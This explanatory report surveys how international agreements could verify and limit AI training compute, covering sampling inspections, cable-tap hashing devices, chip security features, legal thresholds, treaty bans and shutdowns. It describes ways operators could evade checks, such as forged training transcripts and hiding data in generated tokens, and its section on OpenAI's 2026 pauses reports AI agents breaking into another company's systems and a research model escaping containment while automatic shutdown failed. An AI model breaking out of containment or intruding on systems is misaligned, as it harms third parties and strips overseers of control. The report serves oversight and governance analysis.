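Rerunning a model's training may not reproduce the original exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, and these small differences grow over many steps. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a mismatch between the hash of a model and that of its rerun therefore proves nothing. Inspectors have to accept results that are close enough, which makes some cheating possible to hide. Inference is easier to check because it is already repeatable to the last bit on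 the same hardware with the same settings. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes this practical for a large commercial model.

A more serious problem is that a developer might forge a transcript that leads to the real weights. Researchers have already defeated an early version of this kind of check, and a government with a strong motive might use more compute on the forgery than on the training. To make forgery harder, Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so that a developer could not pass off one long run as several short ones. The developer could also commit to the training data in advance, though this doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

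Newer protocols improve how samples are selected. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first publishes a hash covering all the checkpoints of each stage of training. A random number then determines which segments the checker will rerun, so the trainer can't prepare just those segments. *OVIG* (2026) uses the same order when a customer hires a provider to train a model, and the provider is paid only if every sampled segment passes. Both protocols verify only declared training, so they wouldn't find a run that an operator left out.

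Shavit's snapshots of model weights could reveal a prohibited training run, but only on chips that save them, and many older chips lack the necessary security features. The chips' built-in software also can't reliably distinguish neural network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit expects some chips would have to be exempt at first.

### How many samples are enough

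Inspectors can afford to rerun only a small part of a site's work, but random sampling helps here as it does with a chip register. If a fraction f of the work is undeclared or falsely declared, and they check n samples chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

To apply this to the site with a million H100-equivalents, divide its year into equal units of chip time. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes up about 0.53% of them, so 560 samples give the inspectors

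1 − (1 − 0.0053)⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

| Hidden training run | Share of the site's work in a year | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.053% | 5,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.53% | 560 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.3% | 55 |

The calculation assumes that the inspectors draw samples from all of the chips' time, including the hours the operator reports as idle. If they draw only from a list of declared jobs, they can never sample a run that the operator left off the list. The calculation also assumes that the operator can no longer change its records once it learns which samples the inspectors want.

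The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If a check catches only half of false records, the inspectors need about 1,120 samples instead of 560. The check must also pass every true record. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per sample, 560 samples would produce five or six alarms at a site where every record was true, and the inspectors would have to investigate each one.

The number of samples is also a poor measure of the work involved. When a training run uses 100,000 chips, an inspector can't rerun one chip's share on its own, because the chips depend on one another's results. The inspector has to repeat whole training steps, and a cluster of 1,000 similar chips would take at least 100 times as long over each step.

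Shavit samples chips instead of chip time and accounts for chips that have saved no snapshot. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in a month is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. In one example, a year-long run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 4,030 of an owner's 100,000 H100s, if they work at full speed. A randomly chosen chip then has a 4.03% × 95% ≈ 3.8% chance of providing evidence of the run, and sampling 60 chips a year is enough for a 90% chance of catching it.

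Checking chips worldwide would take many more inspections. Shavit assumed a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that about 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance, again, of catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit's assumed stock equals about 30 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten counted the equivalent of about 20 million, and the stock tripled in 2025, so the world may already have more than Shavit assumed. The number of inspectors would have to grow in proportion to the stock.

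### Devices on the network cables

The results of a run must leave the data centre to be of much use to anyone outside, and they normally leave by cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that copies all traffic in and out of a data centre and calculates hashes of it. The inspector receives only the hashes but can later request the data behind any of them. A separate secure facility then reruns the work to check that the declared programs produced those data. By the sampling formula, if 0.1% of the records were falsely reported, 3,200 such requests would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

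Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive splitters in the optical fibres give each side its own copy of the signals, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the hashes are correct. The device rewrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise encode messages in the unused parts or in the timing.

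The largest remaining leak is the text that the models produce. A rerun has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, the short piece of text that a model generates at each step. At a site where 200,000 chips each generate 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer, and exactly repeatable inference would largely close the gap. The device also does nothing about forbidden work whose results stay inside the building, or about other ways out, such as radio signals or a disk in someone's pocket. Cankaya and colleagues have not tested it in practice. They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of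 engineers.

Inspectors could also tap the cables between the chips, which carry the corrections that the chips exchange during a training run. Baker and colleagues propose comparing this traffic with the declared work. This would be a more direct test than measuring power use, but somebody still has to develop a way to reconstruct a workload from the traffic.

Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips so that large training runs become impractical. For example, groups of 128 chips could keep fast links among themselves but have only slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text for customers but not training updates. A single group of 128 H100s would need about four years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would need physical access but no access to code, and the equipment would require only minor changes.

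Methods such as DiLoCo make this limit less effective because they need far less communication between groups. The limit would have to be low enough to block them too, and at some point it would also slow down legitimate services, especially those that handle images or video.

### Functions built into the chips

A chip could store evidence of its own activity. Shavit's snapshots depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others have also built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets a program work on encrypted data that no one, including the chip's owner, can read. The chip then signs the result to confirm which program produced it. Companies use these features for ordinary cybersecurity, so much of the necessary technology already exists.

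Features built into the chips offer the most detailed view of a workload but require the most trust. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. An owner has unlimited time alone with its chips, and Shavit notes that hardware experts generally consider a chip's protections breakable under those conditions. Most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide, so Shavit combines the built-in features with physical inspections.

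James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues have proposed a design called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. It puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared workload, or control which other chips it may connect to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the processor could keep a running total of the FLOP used, record hashes of the training data and help prove that certain operations did not take place. In principle, the inspector could use this to answer the question about the million H100-equivalents directly.

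In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A related idea, in which a training run starts only after several governments have signed it with cryptographic keys, had no prototype as of April 2026. Its designers would have to decide, among other things, what happens if a government doesn't respond.

The supply chain is another problem for an agreement between rivals. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust a security processor designed in California, and American inspectors would feel the same about one from Huawei. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for detecting malicious circuits in chips, which concluded that no single method is good enough against a highly capable state. They therefore designed a device that doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

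### Inspectors on site

Resident inspectors would mainly make the other methods harder to cheat, since they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. They can guard the power sensors and network devices, supervise Kimpson's reference recordings, look for cables that bypass the monitored ones, and check that the chips still match their serial numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp think their sensor would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. For operators who don't want foreigners in the building, Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral place instead.

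People can also provide evidence that instruments miss. A large training run involves many employees, some of whom might report a violation or contradict one another in interviews. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use, because they need no new technology, but can't say how effective they would be. That depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and a government running a secret project can choose its staff with both in mind.

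Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, although most of the approaches they reviewed need years of development. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. For this estimate, they deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites.

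In 2026, researchers showed on real chips that electrical current reveals training, and they tested their methods against attempts to disguise it. So far, the sensors for measuring current have been used only on single chips, Rahman and Tajdari have worked with machines of up to eight chips, and the facility-wide method has been tested only in simulation. A company that wants to prove its compliance could use such methods fairly soon, but they are much further from being good enough to convince one government that another, with its own chip designers and intelligence services, has not cheated.

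### Trade secrets, privacy and military work

The records that inspectors want to check include model weights, training data and code, which are a company's most valuable property. Records of inference contain customers' conversations, and some data centres are used by armed forces or intelligence agencies. An operator could reasonably object that inspectors might use their access for espionage.

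Most proposals would protect these records with a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The operator at first hands over only hashes. When the inspectors select a sample, the operator brings the original data to the cluster, where an agreed program checks them against the hashes and reruns the work. Only a "pass" or "fail" leaves the cluster, which is far too little information to contain a model. The two main parts of Harack and colleagues' scheme are a mutually verified data centre of this kind and monitoring devices at the sites themselves.

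Confidential Computing could do something similar inside a single machine. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model confidentially. The pilot is evidence that the procedure works between willing partners, but it did not test the procedure against a hostile state.

These safeguards seem to protect trade secrets well enough to make inspections acceptable in principle. The main remaining risk is the trusted cluster, because somebody has to supply its chips, and a hidden weakness in them could expose all the data the cluster processes. But the cluster handles only samples, so it can be small, and both sides can examine it far more thoroughly than a whole data centre.

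Customers' privacy gets less protection. Under Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, an operator must store all the data behind the hashes, including what people typed, for as long as the agreement requires. Even if inspectors never read these conversations, a thief or a domestic court might obtain them. Shorter storage periods would reduce this risk but would give inspectors less time to ask for a sample.

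Power measurements can also reveal details of the models themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models. Recognising training takes much less detail. Their classifier worked almost as well after they cut the number of readings per second by a factor of 256, and the method for whole buildings needs only two readings a second. An agreement could limit the sensors to the detail needed to recognise training.

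Like Sastry and colleagues, Baker and colleagues worry about concentrated information and power and would leave small-scale computing alone. They would inspect only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

National security is the hardest part of the objection to answer. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so declaring the location and size of a military data centre is conceivable. Letting a rival's inspectors fit sensors to it is a much bigger step, and hashes do not help if even the timing of the activity is secret. A government could ask for an exemption for such sites, but the exempt capacity would then go unchecked. With 10,000 exempt H100-equivalents, the government could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 195 days.

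## Thresholds, bans and shutdowns

Inspectors need to know which training runs a rule covers. Lawmakers have usually set a compute threshold above which a developer has to report its work or take precautions. A rule based on dangerous abilities would be more precise, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

A developer can calculate compute in advance. Training a language model takes about six operations for each weight the model uses and each token in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

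6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A little over three times as much data would have taken the run past 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in European law.

### Thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
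| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In effect since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents to the state |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the federal government about training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests |

None of these rules forbids a training run or requires a developer to get permission for one. In Europe the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". A developer can try to rebut it, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. In California the heaviest duties, including the safety framework, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the website TensorFeed. The American order also had a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological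 sequences such as DNA.

The largest companies can use the same documents to comply with the two surviving laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws and applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally.

### How many models cross the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep buying more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such thresholds will cover in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

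| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

If the counts grow exponentially at a constant rate from their 2025 levels to these medians, there would be about 65 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 11 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. Any actual count for 2026 is partly guesswork, because developers often don't disclose their training compute. Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle, since each of the five largest data centres could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three days at 30% utilisation.

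The number of models a law covers will differ from Kumar and Manning's forecast. Some models are available only in China, where neither European nor American rules apply. But a company that modifies someone else's model may have its own duties, and Kumar and Manning did not count such cases.

A threshold can also move with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Such a threshold is forecast to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model at the frontier today drops out of that range in about 17 months, however dangerous it is. A moving threshold therefore suits rules about the newest models, such as a duty to test them before release. It makes less sense for dangers that remain as the frontier advances, such as a model's ability to help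 someone make a pathogen.

### Treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements go further and would ban training above a set amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four that specify numerical limits. The strictest is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which limits unregistered clusters to 16 chips. The others come from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

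| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Oversight of hardware faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not given | not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because from then on governments would have to control inference as well as training. Nobody knows how much compute such a system needs, so they chose a limit slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025. By their count, 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded it. People could keep using those models,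 but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what the parties already have.

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every model of 2025, since even Grok 4 took only about half that. Miotti and Aguirre would instead require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, so their schemes depend more on how strict the regulators are. Both also propose a ceiling on processing speed, which brings their schemes closer to a ban. At Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a year at full utilisation yields only about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

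Part of the remaining disagreement is about how long the ban has to last. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what 10²⁷ achieves now, so a limit of 10²⁴ delays that ability three years longer than a limit of 10²⁷. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the stricter limit delays it a little over six years longer.

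Scher and colleagues' proposal would require developers to report training runs above 10²² FLOP and would ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to reach the first threshold at 50% utilisation and two years to reach the second. The owner of an unregistered cluster of this size could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would find it impractical to break the ban. Before starting a run between the two thresholds, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques from an approved list.

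### How thresholds age

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ factorᵗ.

If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in four years. The last column of the table shows how long training would then take on 1,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation. Today it would take 5.3 years.

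| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After four years | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 24 days |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 5 hours |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 27 seconds |

The 3-fold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold, and an Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The bottom row of the table is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that the highest rates could last four years.

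Even the best guess at the rate rests on thin evidence, because researchers infer it from a small number of models whose training compute is often unknown. One critic of an earlier estimate says the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The rate may also depend on the size of the run. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements behave similarly, small runs benefit less than the average suggests, and thresholds become outdated more slowly for someone with a small hidden cluster.

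A regulator can lower the threshold as methods improve. The European Commission can already adjust the EU's threshold, and under Scher and colleagues' agreement the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days. But a lower threshold means policing smaller sites, and outsiders can rarely find one as small as one megawatt. After four years of improvement at the threefold rate, a site that size could do in under a month what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At the tenfold rate, it would reach that point in less than two years.

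Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some such restriction. These restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research, because there would be no researchers to interview. They are also much more intrusive than counting chips, and a government could hide a few dozen researchers more easily than a large data centre.

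### What a training threshold misses

A developer can make a finished model more capable without another large training run. Fine-tuning, or training the model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. SB 53 counts a developer's own later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. But a different company could download an open model just below the threshold and improve it considerably using far less than 10²⁶ FLOP of its own. Scher's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to close this gap for models that already exist.

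Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the compute. A ban on large training runs would prevent developers from creating new large models to distil, but they could still use existing ones.

Heavy use of inference is harder to cover with a training threshold. A model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training takes only 10²⁴ with enough computation at the time of use. None of the threshold laws the paper compares imposes a duty based on inference. Barnett replies that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, the user will need a large cluster, which inspectors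 may already be watching. That answer works under an agreement that provides for inspectors, but not under the laws now in force.

The researcher Sara Hooker concluded in 2024 that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Her criticism applies more to bans than to reporting duties, because a ban set at the wrong threshold either stops useful work or permits the development it was meant to prevent, while a reporting threshold that is too low makes some harmless developers fill in forms.

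### Bans on building data centres

A government could also limit compute by stopping data centre construction. In the United States this idea has supporters in both parties, mostly for reasons that have little to do with advanced AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, has introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. In November 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, the Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues to pass a moratorium before they lost their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes residents' complaints about electricity prices, water and air pollution, noise and secretive deals with local officials. On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national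 moratorium on buildup* (2026) links the public backlash to energy costs and the environment. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”* calls for a pause until people know more about the sites.

The motive matters because less drastic measures than a moratorium can address local grievances. Hawley has also co-sponsored the GRID Act, which would make data centres bring their own power supply so that households don't pay for it. If Congress passed that bill and electricity prices stabilised, much of the support for a moratorium might disappear while AI computing kept growing.

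A construction ban is unusually easy to check, since satellites can see a building site. It would slow AI development only gradually, because existing data centres could keep operating. Colossus 2, for example, could still complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks. Owners could also install newer chips in existing buildings unless the law forbade it. Epoch AI's growth figures for the largest site imply that computing capacity per megawatt has been rising about 1.4-fold a year. If that continued, existing sites could double their capacity in two years without additional power. A ban in one country would also encourage companies to build elsewhere.

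### Powering chips off

Shutting down the chips themselves takes effect immediately. Under Scher's agreement, governments would gather all but the smallest clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors could verify that the chips were off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the fallback where inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing. It avoids most of the difficulties of checking workloads, because a disconnected chip draws no power and an inspector can see that it isn't training a model without the owner's code or a classifier.

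A shutdown is expensive because it also stops permitted uses. Barnett points out that the owners would lose all the economic benefit of running existing models. A government whose hospitals, companies and army depend on those models might hesitate to order one, and that dependence is growing.

The chips also remain usable. With a million H100-equivalents, an owner who expelled the inspectors and restored the power could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 47 hours, leaving other governments about two days to respond. Destroying the chips would give them much more warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped both its AI chips and the industry that makes them. They nevertheless chose to keep the chips so that existing AI could still be used, and to rely on verification and the threat of enforcement.

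A shutdown cannot undo a finished training run. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and Barnett calls verifiably deleting them an unsolved problem.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has halted some of its own work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, after its AI agents had broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had also introduced new monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much compute as the inference it monitored. If the staff on call could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the work.

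The new system soon failed in a real emergency. On 20 September a research model got out of its restricted training environment. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

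OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

In November OpenAI described a central control that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order (*Managing frontier AI risk*). The system also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which took at least several minutes in September even though the alarm worked.

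The episode is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop its most valuable work for eleven days and survive. It is weaker evidence for self-regulation, because OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. A bill introduced in California in December, AB 1, would give the state's Office of Emergency Services the power to order a halt to a model's training, use or release. It would also assign independent evaluators to large developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law could conflict with such rules, since it would override state laws on model development for three years. (A companion bill, SB 27, would limit research compute.)

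An official with this power would still depend on the company's engineers or its cloud provider to carry out the order, and on monitoring good enough to show when to give it. Developers save checkpoints during training, so they can usually resume a halted run from the last one. An unnecessary halt therefore does little lasting harm, which should make officials more willing to order one early.

### A sudden jump when the ban ends

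Critics of a ban argue that it would store up progress and release it all at once. Suppose governments ban large training runs for four years but let companies keep buying chips for inference. If the largest possible run grows in line with chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, and methods improve threefold a year, then on the day the ban ends a developer could train a model with the equivalent of

2.5⁴ × 3⁴ ≈ 3,200 times

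as much compute as before. Without the ban, companies and governments would have met this increase in stages and could have learned from each one. With it, they would face a much more capable model after four years without practice.

The size of the jump depends on what else the agreement restricts. If chip sales stayed flat and limits on research held improvements in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the jump after four years would be only about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5), roughly how much the compute used in frontier training runs has been growing each year. A ban on building data centres also leads to a smaller jump than a ban on training, because companies cannot accumulate chips they have nowhere to install.

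Governments could also lift a ban in steps. They might raise the limit tenfold, let developers train and test models of that size for some months, and raise it again only if the results were reassuring. This seems to answer the objection as long as governments control how the ban ends. It fails if the agreement collapses, for instance because one side finds the other's secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Parties in a hurry could then use all the accumulated chips and methods. The objection therefore supports limiting chips and research along with training, but it is a weak argument for having no limit unless one expects the agreement to break down.

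### Who controls the controllers

Whoever controlled compute would have great power. Under Scher's agreement, this would at first be the governments of the United States and China, which would form the executive council, make major decisions by consensus and deny AI chips to countries that did not join. Either government could block a later relaxation of the limits. Officials would know where nearly all AI chips were and what they were computing, and would keep track of researchers. An authoritarian government could use the same information against its opponents. It could also approve its own projects and refuse those of its critics.

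Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could be abused, but they consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

This reply is persuasive only to readers who already think that superintelligence may come soon and that a few people could control it. Anyone who doubts either claim will think that the agreement is sure to concentrate power, while the concentration it is meant to prevent is speculative. The proposed safeguards are also weak at the highest level, because the two governments with the most to gain from bending the rules would oversee the body that enforces them.

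Controlling compute can also strengthen large companies. Barnett recommends keeping chips traceable by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from the cloud, which would leave more of the world's hardware with a few providers. Voluntary restraint by the leading developers carries a similar risk, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be forming a cartel. Sam Altman of OpenAI helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development, according to TechSpot.

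How much power a rule gives governments depends heavily on its threshold. SB 53 gives California's officials information about a handful of rich companies but no control over what they train. A rule that starts at 10²² FLOP would let two governments veto a training run that takes a week on half a million dollars' worth of chips.

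## How much of the compute goes to research

Compute thresholds apply to single training runs, but developers also use their chips for a great deal of other research. A compute account shows how much. It starts from all the computing that a company used over a period and divides the total by purpose:

| Item | What it covers | Research compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Trials of new methods, failed runs, models the company never releases | Yes |
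| Data generation | Running models to produce training material | Yes |
| Final training runs | All stages of training a released model | Yes |
| Internal AI agents | Models that write code, run experiments and analyse results for the staff | Yes, if the work helps to improve models |
| Customers | Answering the public and paying companies | No |

Each operation should be counted only once. For example, when a model attempts problems during the reinforcement learning stage of a final run, those attempts count as part of the final run, not as data generation. Time when chips sit idle is charged to whoever reserved them if the account is in dollars, but is left out if the account is in operations.

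### Total capacity

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity over time. It used data centres with 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year were the same mix that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier, and dividing the added power among the chip types. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

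The researchers checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of the year by the hourly price of a chip gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The estimates from power and spending agree less well for 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

Anthropic's total is less certain, because the main source for it is a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its Amazon and Google chips. These are its estimates for the five developers it tracks, at the end of 2025:

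| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If a chip takes three months to go into service, about 16 million were running. The central estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips running. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%.

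The rest of the compute served smaller developers, users of freely downloadable models, and other kinds of AI such as recommender systems and image generators. Frontier developers may soon take over much of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the total, and their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, their share would reach two fifths after about two and a half years.

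### Items that are hard to classify

Developers don't control all of the compute that runs their models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own hardware, and OpenAI doesn't pay for those chips. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts all of the revenue as its own. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting when deciding whether to count this compute, and estimates that the choice may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. A regulator interested in research has good reason to leave out any of this compute that the developer cannot reassign to experiments.

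The research share is hard to estimate for Google and Meta for a different reason. Both also use AI chips for recommender systems, and research on these overlaps with research on frontier models. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to other companies but also provides Gemini models to businesses. The interval for Google DeepMind is wide largely because it is unclear how Google divides its compute among these uses.

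The most important use of compute that is hard to classify is running AI models for a company's own research. When an AI agent fixes a failed experiment for an OpenAI researcher, the chips perform the same kind of calculation as when it fixes a customer's website. Dividing compute into "training" and "inference" would put both tasks under inference, even though the researcher's experiment is part of making the next model.

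The use of inference for research grew quickly in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The organisation's agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than the people worked.

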